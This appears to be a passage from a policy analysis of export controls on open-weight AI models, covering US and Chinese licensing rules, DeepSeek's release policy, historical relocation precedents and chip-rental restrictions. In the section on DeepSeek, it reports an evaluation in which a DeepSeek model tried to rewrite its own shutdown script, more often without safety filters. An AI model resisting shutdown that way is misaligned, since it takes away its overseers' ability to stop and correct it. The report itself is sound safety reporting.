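The terms of GLM-5.3's licence suggest a similar mixture of safety and commercial motives. Companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before they can sell access to the model. That could keep a risky model away from careless hosts, but it also forces the largest cloud companies to deal with Z.ai. By early October, Amazon's cloud service was offering GLM-5.3 and sharing the revenue with Z.ai, according to 第一财经. Brand and Lambert note that open licences are generally becoming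 more restrictive, with DeepSeek's MIT licence an exception.

Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many. A month earlier, China had proposed restricting models above 2 trillion parameters. Z.ai appears to have released the smaller model to stay below that threshold, though this is the easiest case to misread.

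The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives another explanation. American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation, which slowed Chinese development, and the US rule of 19 November made it harder to rent advanced chips abroad. GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also attributes the Chinese industry's troubles to these American measures. Z.ai said its next model would be much larger and would arrive soon, which suggests that the company was not trying to stay below 2 trillion parameters.

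A company's dealings inside China could help show whether an export rule or a commercial decision explains its not publishing its weights. An export rule would still let it give the weights to a Chinese bank to run on the bank's own servers, but a company that wanted to keep all customers on its paid service would refuse. If several developers began supplying weights privately to Chinese customers while publishing nothing, export controls would be a likely cause.

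### DeepSeek's own conditions

In December DeepSeek adopted a risk policy that resembles a self-imposed licensing system. The policy requires separate approval for hosted access and for publishing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

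In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones. If the new model is weaker than the best open model, DeepSeek can publish it under normal procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, reduce them and get approval from its ethics committee. If it matches the leading closed ones in any area, DeepSeek can publish it only after documenting a sufficient margin of safety.

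DeepSeek will test all candidates without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a recent Concordia AI evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters and 40% of the time without them.

Because the comparison is with other companies' models, a rival's release can change the result. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that needed committee approval for its cyber risk last month may no longer need it. American chip controls could have a similar effect. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, to grow to about nine months if they lost all access to distillation.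 A company that far behind would have fewer models in its own strictest category, and so fewer reasons to withhold weights.

As with MiniMax, the policy could also serve commercial aims. It relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numbers, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety analyses. 刘 (2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) doubts whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with profit. If DeepSeek withholds a strong model next year, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the committee, the sales department or the commerce ministry made the decision.

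### Does uncertainty alone deter publication?

A government might discourage open releases without refusing any licences, by leaving developers unsure what it will do. But uncertainty about a future ban can also lead them to release sooner. In the earlier example, a rushed release is worth 80 today and a properly tested one is worth 100 next month. If a ban comes before then, the company can publish only its smaller model, worth 40. It should publish now if it thinks the chance of a ban is above one in three, and finish testing if the chance is lower.

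A company will probably delay publishing a model's weights if its lawyers think there is even a modest chance that doing so now is a crime. American developers have some reason to worry after the June letter to Anthropic, and Chinese developers might too if officials interpreted the ban on malicious-code technology broadly.

So far, there is little evidence that uncertainty has deterred many releases of finished models. Webster points out that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since January 2025, yet companies have kept publishing. Direct American pressure hasn't stopped them either. Z.ai was already on the US Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. After the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's access to federal contracts in October, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models efficiently. Reflection released Beam four months after Commerce showed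 that it could restrict a model by letter.

None of these developers faced a rule that made its own release unlawful, though, and most had already paid for training, after which publishing a model costs little. Companies commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a new model a year or more before release, and an investor who isn't sure the company will be allowed to publish it may prefer to fund a closed model. Releases in late 2026 mostly reflect decisions companies made before the June letter and the October draft, so any effect on investment would not show up until 2027 or later.

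## Would releases move to other countries?

A developer that can't publish a model at home might try to publish it from another country. It is much easier for its users to download a model already published abroad. On a one-gigabit connection, a file the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a little over six hours to download.

Older controls on encryption, gun designs and chips suggest that users readily switch to foreign sources, while developers move abroad only when they have little to relocate. People who warn that controls would drive open models abroad often treat these two kinds of movement as one, though the second is much harder.

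### Encryption, gun files and chip standards

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The export rules covered software on a disk but not a printed book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed a newer version in a set of volumes running to more than 6,000 pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected by hand to produce a legal international edition. (The trick would not work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights would fill roughly 900 million pages.)

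Other people wrote encryption software outside the United States. Two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, built the free library that became OpenSSL, and in 1999 the American company RSA hired them to run an Australian subsidiary that could sell worldwide. That June, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. The US government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then export most retail encryption products, and programmers could post source code after notifying officials.

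The controls had still made a difference for most of a decade. Netscape gave foreign users a version of its browser with deliberately short encryption keys, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one of them in eight days on borrowed computers. Ordinary users got weak encryption, though anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption. An article in Just Security similarly predicts that partial limits on access to open models would be porous and would reduce the United States' influence.

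The gun files show that an order to remove files achieves little once people have copies. In May 2013, people downloaded Defense Distributed's plans for a plastic pistol more than 100,000 times in about two days before the State Department told the company to remove them. The plans remained available on file-sharing sites. When a federal judge in Seattle blocked the company from reposting its files in 2018, copies stayed up on other websites. New designs also came from abroad. In 2020, a designer in Germany released plans for a semi-automatic gun that needs no regulated parts, and rebels in Myanmar later built and used it.

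The RISC-V Foundation is the clearest example of an organisation that moved. It was registered in the United States and maintained RISC-V, a free standard for the basic commands that a processor carries out. In November 2019, six months after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the foundation said it would move to Switzerland because foreign members worried about American trade restrictions. It completed the move in March 2020.

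No American rule restricted RISC-V when its foundation moved to Switzerland, and the foundation had hardly anything to move, because it publishes documents and its members' engineers stayed where they were. In 2023, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to limit American work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. The move offered the foundation's American members little protection, because such a rule would apply to them wherever the foundation was registered.

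In all these cases, users got what they wanted from abroad. Development also moved abroad, but only in fields where a few skilled people could do the work on ordinary computers. Young and Hudson could work from published mathematics in their spare time, but a team that wants to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro needs thousands of advanced chips.

### Users can switch without anyone moving

Switching to a foreign open model is already routine. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The city must have started work before the order, so the release was not a response to it. But the release shows that a government with no frontier laboratory can adapt someone else's weights.

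The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. He is mostly right about copying, but he leaves out that law-abiding companies are most of the market. If a ban moved them to other models, Moonshot would lose a good deal of business.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a July 2026 article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal of the June order as evidence that Washington can't sustain a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The order's history doesn't really establish this, because Commerce lifted the restriction after Anthropic built a new classifier and promised closer cooperation, and customers had less than three weeks to leave.

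Users who switch may find it hard to switch back. An article in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms sold in Africa, and describes how Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a position in its own network. The comparison is too pessimistic about weights already downloaded, since nobody can withdraw them and a business can replace a model far more cheaply than a phone network. It applies better to future versions. Rio, for example, can't improve on Qwen for long without new releases from Alibaba.

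### Moving the file and the people

The weights file is the easiest thing for a developer to move and also the easiest to regulate. An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If BIS required a licence to publish weights, an American company couldn't avoid it by uploading them from a subsidiary in Toronto, because sending the file to Toronto would also be an export. China's draft would likewise require a licence to send an unpublished restricted model out of the country.

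Weights can leak even if no developer relocates. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the file on an internet forum, and Meta never regained control of it. A strict export control would prevent official releases more reliably than leaks.

Instead of exporting existing weights, a developer could train a new model abroad. The United States could respond with a foreign direct product rule like the one in the 2025 framework, which has not applied to any weights since November 2026. If the Bureau of Industry and Security restored that rule without the exemption for published models, a team that moved from San Francisco to Paris and trained on Nvidia chips would still need an American licence to publish.

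That team could escape only by using chips made without American technology, which for practical purposes means Chinese ones. (An American court could punish the team's American members, but a French company with no business in the United States might ignore the rule and accept the risk of losing its chip supply.)

Engineers can usually emigrate. The 2025 framework controlled model weights but not most of what engineers know about training models, though BIS could extend controls to that knowledge. In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to give foreigners technical help with encryption products, which is one reason RSA hired people who had done their work in Australia.

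China can more directly stop people from leaving. In March 2026 officials called the two founders of the AI company Manus to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz (2026).

### Moving the company: what happened to Manus

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and website building. A Chinese entrepreneur founded the company in 2022 and moved it to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026).

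On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it, Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta and Manus then unwound the deal, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

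The agency used China's rules for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported use of those rules to prohibit a foreign takeover in AI. The order gave no reasons, but it referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the Singapore registration. The firm concludes that an offshore company can still face Chinese review if its founders, core technology or research have ties to the mainland.

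The Manus case is weaker evidence about relocation alone. Manus relocated, and Beijing intervened only after an American company bought it. A developer that moved to Singapore, stayed independent and kept publishing weights would not pose the same problem for officials.

Moonshot would probably have a harder time leaving than Manus did. Manus built agent software that ran largely on other companies' models, whereas Moonshot trains its own very large models. Since October 2026, companies have had to register when ownership or control of a listed technology passes to a foreign party. The registration requirement alone wouldn't let the ministry block a transfer, but it would alert officials early enough to start a security review or stop the founders from leaving the country.

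American companies face fewer obstacles of this kind. A start-up can set up in Canada or France without an export licence. The US government reviews foreign purchases of American companies, but it doesn't generally stop an American founder from starting again abroad. Under a strict export control, however, the founder couldn't take the old model along.

### Moving the computing power

Chips are the best current example of displacement, because Chinese developers have already moved much of their computing abroad. American rules kept the most advanced chips out of China, but BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries.

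In July 2026, the US government said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). By early November, the company was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Nvidia had begun to tighten its own terms by then. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing 2026) describes a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at Nvidia's cloud partners and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of its B300 chips.

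With the rule that took effect on 19 November, the US is trying to restrict advanced chips based on who a data centre's customers are. Anyone who supplies these chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials judge applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

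A data centre that buys its chips first and finds Chinese customers later also needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one if they want to continue.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform:

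760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

The illustrative model used earlier, with 2 trillion parameters and 100 billion active, took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Training it on 760 H100s would take nearly two years, and the model would be obsolete by then. A company couldn't get around this by combining several clusters of 700 chips, because the rule counts the total capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one. It could still use small, separate clusters for experiments or some kinds of post-training.

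The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This directly affects relocation, because Manus moved to Singapore.

A Chinese laboratory that truly moved its headquarters abroad and had no Chinese parent might not be covered by the wording of the American rule, although data centres also have to check for Chinese ownership and control. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a new reason to leave China, but Beijing has shown that leaving may not free them from Chinese review.

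Early effects are visible in the market. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data centres were seeking American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. Its unnamed sources said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power, which hasn't happened yet. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, though it could equally want to reassure investors.

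The longer-run effect depends on China's own chip production. Experts quoted in an AFP story, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), said the restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more incentive to develop advanced semiconductors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that robust enforcement would double the American lead in available computing in 2027, from 6 times what Chinese companies have to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could reach 17 times if Chinese chip production disappoints, or shrink to 5 times if it goes well. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose is more likely than either.

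### Where controls still work after publication

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Because a government can no longer control who gets a published model, it has to look for something else that users need and can't easily copy.

Chips are the obvious candidate for controls, but how well those controls work depends on what the government wants to prevent. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so five ordinary eight-chip servers could run one copy. That is about 5% of the November rule's threshold, so a criminal group or a small intelligence unit that rented those servers would stay well below it.

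A company would need far more chips to serve millions of customers or to train a successor. Chip controls can therefore restrict large-scale use of a published model and delay the next one. They can do little about a single dangerous user, who is the main concern in most arguments for controlling open weights.

Hosting companies are another chokepoint, and MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail a safety test relies on them. But developers and determined users can bypass American hosts. Alibaba runs a rival model-sharing site, ModelScope, and in 2023 the French company Mistral released model weights through a file-sharing link, without a hosting company.

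Controls would matter most at the laboratory, before it publishes a model's weights. A government can impose them there only when the laboratory, its staff or its chips are within its reach, and for the strongest open models that is in most cases the Chinese government.

### Does restriction displace the danger?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against restricting open weights. Gomes argues that people who lose access to open models and get nothing in return will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. This would make their activity harder to observe without making it safer.

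Developing countries would lose the most. Gomes cites 2025 figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. A country with almost no capacity can't train its own strong model, but it can download and adapt a smaller one.

There is evidence that releases would move to other countries, but it is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither is about open weights. At around $30,000 a chip, the network moved some 5,000 chips, which would be useful to a laboratory but is a small fraction of what the largest ones use. The smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, but not that they evade them enough to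 make the controls ineffective.

Displacement also benefits a government if it delays people and costs them money. A control that leaves a hacker with a model six months older than the newest makes that hacker less dangerous. Gomes is more persuasive about lawful users, who gain nothing from evasion and may end up with a worse supplier.

Gomes's Brazilian proposal would put the safeguards in hardware. Chips would produce signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority, and the most capable models would run only on registered machines. Older chips would stay outside this system for years. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with open weights, because a model that runs only where an authority permits can't be downloaded and used by anyone who wants it.

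### Four combinations of controls

A strict control here means that developers need a license to publish any model near the frontier, and that the government decides each application individually and often refuses. The United States, China, both or neither could have such a rule.

| Strict control in | Where strong new open models would come from | Effect on the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| The United States only | China | Little change at first |
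| China only | American developers, if they choose to publish | Likely to stall for months or longer |
| Both | Other countries, and leaks | Likely to stall longest |
| Neither | Mostly China | Keeps improving, more slowly if chips run short |

A strict American rule alone would hardly affect the best available open model, because American companies don't make it. A threshold of 10^26 operations might not cover any of the open releases American developers have made so far. If BIS set the threshold low enough to cover them, users would lose models such as Reflection's Beam and turn to Chinese ones. The United States would also be less able to replace Chinese models if Beijing later closed them, because fewer American developers would have the necessary experience and customers.

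Few American developers would move abroad in response, because they could earn money immediately by selling access from home instead of spending a year building a laboratory elsewhere to give a model away. A foundation or a university group might move, but neither usually has the chips for a frontier model.

A strict Chinese rule alone would do much more damage. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available and would be the strongest open model. Under the thresholds in the October draft, Chinese companies could still publish models under 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 operations once those models had dropped out of the world's top ten, so open releases would continue but fall further behind.

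OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could fill the gap almost at once, since each has a closed model stronger than any open one. But they have chosen not to publish those models, and they would have even less reason to if their cheapest competitors left. Meta's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 is the most promising exception. An American company might well decide that becoming the world's default supplier was worth a large release, but it would probably release a model just good enough to win that position.

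Relocation would be most attractive if both governments imposed strict rules, because a developer in a third country would then have almost no competitors. Ten thousand H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could finish the same 1.8 × 10^25-operation run in about 52 days, and several countries have that many chips. The developer would also have to pay for the experiments that come before the final run, hire a team with frontier experience and accept giving the model away.

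Releases might take a year or two to move to other countries, and the United States could prevent the move by extending its rule to models trained abroad on American chips. Until then, the best open model would be either the last one released before the rules took effect or one that leaked. Smaller models would keep improving, since better training methods let developers get better results from the same amount of computing, and after a few years they might overtake that model.

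With neither rule, Chinese companies would continue to set the pace, and their chip supply would probably matter more than any export rule on weights. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is five months behind the best closed model at release, its lag grows from five months to eleven before the next release and averages eight. With yearly releases, the lag grows to seventeen months and averages eleven.

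Doubling Moonshot's release interval would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model was as close to the frontier as before. Other developers release at different times, which would reduce the effect on the best available open model, but the November rule limits all Chinese developers at once. Although the rule doesn't mention publication, it could hold back open models more than an American licence requirement for uploading them would.
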